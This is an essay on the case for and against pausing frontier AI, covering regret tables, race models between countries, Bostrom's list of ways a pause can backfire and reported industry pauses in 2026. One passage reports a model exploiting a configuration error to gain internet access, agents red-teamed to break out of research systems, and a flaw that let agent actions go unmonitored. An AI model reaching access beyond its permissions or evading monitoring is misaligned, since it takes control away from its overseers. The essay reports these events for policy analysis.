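Opponents of a pause sometimes say both that it would lead to an enormous number of deaths and that it would hand AI to a rival. These are mostly alternatives, because both losses occur in full only if the rival keeps AI's benefits to itself. If the rival builds safe AI and shares its medicines, patients still get them, but later. If nobody builds AI, the rival gains nothing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, rightly joins the two losses with an "or", writing that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits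 or puts AI in the hands of authoritarian powers.

### When only one of the AIs is safe

The stakes are higher still if one developer would build a safe AI and the other a fatal one. The table gives years of life per person, with regrets in brackets.

| | Both safe | Both fatal | Only the authority's safe | Only the rival's safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 (0) | 0 (5) | 1,400 (0) | 0 (1,240) | 1,240 |
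| Stay out | 1,240 (160) | 5 (0) | 5 (1,395) | 1,240 (0) | 1,395 |

Minimax regret narrowly favours launching. If the rival were one year behind instead of five, the largest regrets would be nearly equal, at 1,366 and 1,399. The choice also depends on which states the authority considers possible.

| States considered possible | Largest regret from launching | Largest regret from staying out | Choice |
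|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe or both fatal | 5 | 160 | Launch |
| The same, or only the authority's safe | 5 | 1,395 | Launch |
| The same, or only the rival's safe | 1,240 | 160 | Stay out |
| All four | 1,240 | 1,395 | Launch |

An authority will launch if it is certain that its own AI is at least as safe as the rival's, and will stay out if it is certain of the opposite. Governments and companies usually think they are more careful than their rivals, so an authority should be suspicious of its own judgment if it rules out the possibility that only the rival's AI is safe.

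The figure of 1,395 years also depends on a safe AI being able to stop the rival from launching a fatal one later. If it can't, everyone dies in five years whatever the authority does, and staying out loses almost nothing. When the table includes all four states, minimax regret favours launching only if a safe AI has at least an 89% chance of stopping the rival.

To decide whether to launch, an authority that maximises expected value needs to know only how likely its own AI is to be fatal and how likely the rival's is. Whether the two AIs would tend to fail together doesn't affect the expected values. The next table gives the highest risk from the authority's own AI at which launching is still better, again assuming that a safe AI can stop the rival.

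| Risk that the rival's AI is fatal | Cutoff if the rival is five years behind | Cutoff if the rival is one year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 7% |
| 10% | 20% | 12% |
| 20% | 29% | 22% |
| 50% | 56% | 51% |

Without a rival, the cutoff was 97%. A rival with a fairly safe AI lowers it sharply, because people could get nearly the same benefits at less risk by waiting for that AI. So "someone else will build it" is a reason to launch only if the other AI would be nearly as dangerous or more dangerous.

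### Who would control the benefits

These numbers depend on everyone getting the longer life, whoever launches. Suppose instead that the rival keeps its medicines for its own citizens, and that the authority counts only the people of its own country. If the authority stayed out and the rival's AI were safe, those people would have only their present 40 years. Staying out would then have a regret of 1,360 years if both AIs were safe, and its largest regret would be 1,395. The largest regret from launching would be 40 years, if only the rival's AI were safe, so minimax regret would strongly favour launching. The rival's government could make the same calculation and race for the same reason.

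A rival seems unlikely to refuse completely to share its medical advances. A country with a cure for ageing could sell it at a huge profit, and chemists elsewhere could copy many of the drugs. People usually fear that a rival would gain military and political power, which is harder to share.

We can represent that fear as a lower quality of life. Suppose each year under the rival's safe AI were worth half as much as a year under the authority's. If the rival were five years behind with a 10% risk, the authority's cutoff would rise from 20% to 60%. But staying out would still be worth about 620 years if the rival's AI were safe, more than fifteen times the status quo. Someone who expects AI to end ageing and cares mainly about living longer should therefore prefer a rival's safe AI to no AI at all, unless life under the rival would be nearly worthless.

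### When two countries would both pause

The analysis so far has treated the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a real rival would respond to what the authority does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out when two self-interested countries would both pause. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

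The players are two countries, a Frontrunner and a Laggard. Each can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which carries none. Pausing here means developing AI carefully and more slowly, so a country that pauses can still win. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both countries get −C, whoever caused it.

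A mutual pause is stable if neither country would gain by racing while the other pauses. For each country, this requires

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (the other's chance of winning) − 1,

where the chance of winning is the one when both pause, and σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two countries always wins in their formula, so unpredictability seems the better description.

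C + 1 is the distance from catastrophe to victory, and W is the distance from a safe defeat to victory, so the condition depends on how far up the scale from catastrophe to victory a safe defeat lies. If the countries are evenly matched and σ is 0.1, a mutual pause is stable only if a safe defeat is at least 61% of the way up. If σ is 0.2, 43% is enough, because racing gives less of an advantage when luck matters more.

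The paper divides the possible results into four "worlds". The examples here are for σ at 0.1.

| World | What the countries do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Even match, defeat below 61% |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other, otherwise both race | Even match, defeat between 61% and 90% |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Even match, defeat above 90% |
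| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, Laggard races | Frontrunner almost sure to win, defeat below 81% |

A laggard with little chance of winning if everyone is careful has more to gain by cutting corners. A large lead can therefore make the leader willing to pause but the laggard less willing.

Whether a mutual pause is stable depends most on how much better off the winner would be than the loser. If the winner shared a cure for ageing, losing to a rival whose AI was safe would be almost as good as winning, on Bostrom's figures, and a mutual pause could be stable. If the loser kept only 40 years of life while the winner got 1,400, losing would be worth just 3% as much as winning, and both sides would race. A credible agreement to share the benefits could therefore support a pause as much as better evidence of danger would.

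The model leaves out the benefits forgone during a mutual pause. In the model, one country eventually wins safely, and the payoffs are the same however long this takes. On Bostrom's figures, a five-year delay cuts the value of a safe launch by about 11%. If a mutual pause reduced the payoffs of victory and safe defeat by that much, with catastrophe counted as zero, the 61% threshold would rise to about 90%. A one-year delay would raise it only to 67%. A country that breaks the pause also gets the benefits sooner, so long pauses are much harder to keep stable than the published thresholds imply.

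The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys in which many AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of a very bad outcome. The model has each country choose only once, and Roussel and colleagues suggest that a better model would let countries change course over time. They also expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

### What earlier race models assumed

Roussel and colleagues compare their model with several others, including Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which lets developers choose any level of safety instead of just racing or pausing. In that model, a catastrophe is more likely when there are more competitors or when they know more about a rival's progress. The harm from a catastrophe cannot exceed the benefit of winning, though extinction would surely be worse for a country than losing a race. This limit makes a voluntary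 pause harder to explain.

Critics of a pause often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls it a trust dilemma, because racing itself makes a great-power war or a loss of control more likely. Each country would then want to pause if it could trust the other to do the same. A 2026 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon allows for both dilemmas and adds the income that countries earn from AI before the race is over. A country that slows down gives up some of this income at once, while the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is uncertain and shared with its rival.

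Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, W is small and both countries have less reason to race. The models differ mainly in these inputs, which nobody can measure before superintelligence exists.

### Bostrom's list of ways a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. Several involve rivals. Development could move underground or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. A campaign for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race. Countries that signed an agreement could cheat, or accuse each other of cheating until a conflict broke out. An exemption for national security could shift work to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research.

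Other items on the list, such as a recession, a powerful system of control, a premature or permanent pause, and explosive progress afterwards, could happen even without a rival. A pause would also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced, including those from existing AI.

The remaining items concern politics. Badly written rules could add paperwork without making anyone safer. If governments ignored calls for a pause and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to warnings. Some campaigners could turn violent, and AI companies could unite against critics and push safety researchers aside. These are objections to particular campaigns more than to a pause, since a government could pause without any of them happening. Bostrom adds that an unsuccessful campaign could do good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

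A long list of possible harms does not show that they are likely or large. To change the regret table, a critic would have to estimate how much each harm lowers the payoff of pausing. Some of the harms are also unlikely to occur together, because a pause that lets work continue abroad is unlikely to end AI development forever.

### Three kinds of pause

How likely these failures are depends on who pauses. Bostrom thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which a leading developer uses up its own lead. It needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The drawback is that it would be short, because he thinks any current lead is only a few months.

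Even a few months could be useful if safety research is very productive at that stage. At the invented rates used earlier for a newly finished system, six months of research would cut a 20% risk to 9.5%. If research instead removed a steady 10% of the remaining risk each year, six months would cut the risk only to 19%.

A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries a greater risk of bureaucracy, military control and a pause that continues after it is no longer needed. Bostrom worries less about a moratorium that officials introduce for practical reasons than about one that follows a mass movement against AI. A government could also allow development once a system meets safety standards, though he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

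An international prohibition could stop work from moving abroad if inspectors could verify compliance. It would also be the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, since no country would be left to continue development. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres were idle.

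### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI together.

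Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A slower pace is much easier to endorse than to adopt. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay many of the benefits without removing any danger from AI inside the companies.

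OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found ways to reach the internet, and the company fixed the flaws.

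This is some evidence that a short pause can improve safety when there is a powerful system to test. But the account is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't show how much the risk of a catastrophe fell. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that outside reviewers, in a pilot review earlier that year, had found a flaw that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The reviewers had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

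On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced voluntary steps by Anthropic and proposed new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the main voluntary step, a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the first stage of training the company's next model. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety has not improved enough by January.

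If a pause postponed all of AI's benefits by six weeks, and AI would eventually prevent 10% of deaths, about 700,000 more people would die. Cutting the probability of extinction by 0.009 percentage points would make up for that. The pause's actual effects on deaths and extinction risk are probably much smaller, because competitors a few months behind can provide much of the same benefit and create much of the same danger.

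### Whether rivals slowed down

There is little sign that one company's pause led another to stop. OpenAI had been training again for about a month when Anthropic's delay began. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact. Neither statement, as reported, included a matching delay. But this is weak evidence about how rivals would respond to a longer pause, because these pauses were short and recent, and companies do not always announce changes to their training schedules.

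The six-week delay does not seem to have worried investors. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, though the price could have risen for other reasons.

Anthropic is also slowing down from a fast rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company improving at that rate could delay one training run by six weeks and still make more progress in a year than it did the year before.

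### An extra year or two, with a lead of months

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, which resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late. His claim about an extra year or two assumes very productive research. Two years of research would reduce a 20% risk to 5% if it removed half the remaining risk each year, but only to 16% if it removed a tenth each year.

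Amodei also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a delay of one to two years would use up all of it. American companies could delay that long and stay ahead only if China slowed down too or the United States found a way to lengthen its lead. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

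In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on a rival. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that China is a manageable problem. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition rests on the forgone benefits.

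### The positions of the American and Chinese governments

The US government has not required a slowdown. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list President Trump's opposition, the pursuit of profit, and the White House's wish to keep its edge over China among the obstacles. At the end of September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Ya Libnan reported that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

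Amodei has proposed a law that would let the government block training or releases and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs more easily than small ones. His objection is about how those costs affect different companies, so it would apply even if no other country were building AI.

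China's willingness to slow down is harder to judge. The United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes in his second essay. A hotline could help each country learn about the other's accidents, but it wouldn't oblige either one to stop training. Roussel and colleagues cite a critic of a ban who pointed out that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. The plan shows that a large Chinese company intends to compete, but it doesn't show what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered a pause that both sides could verify.
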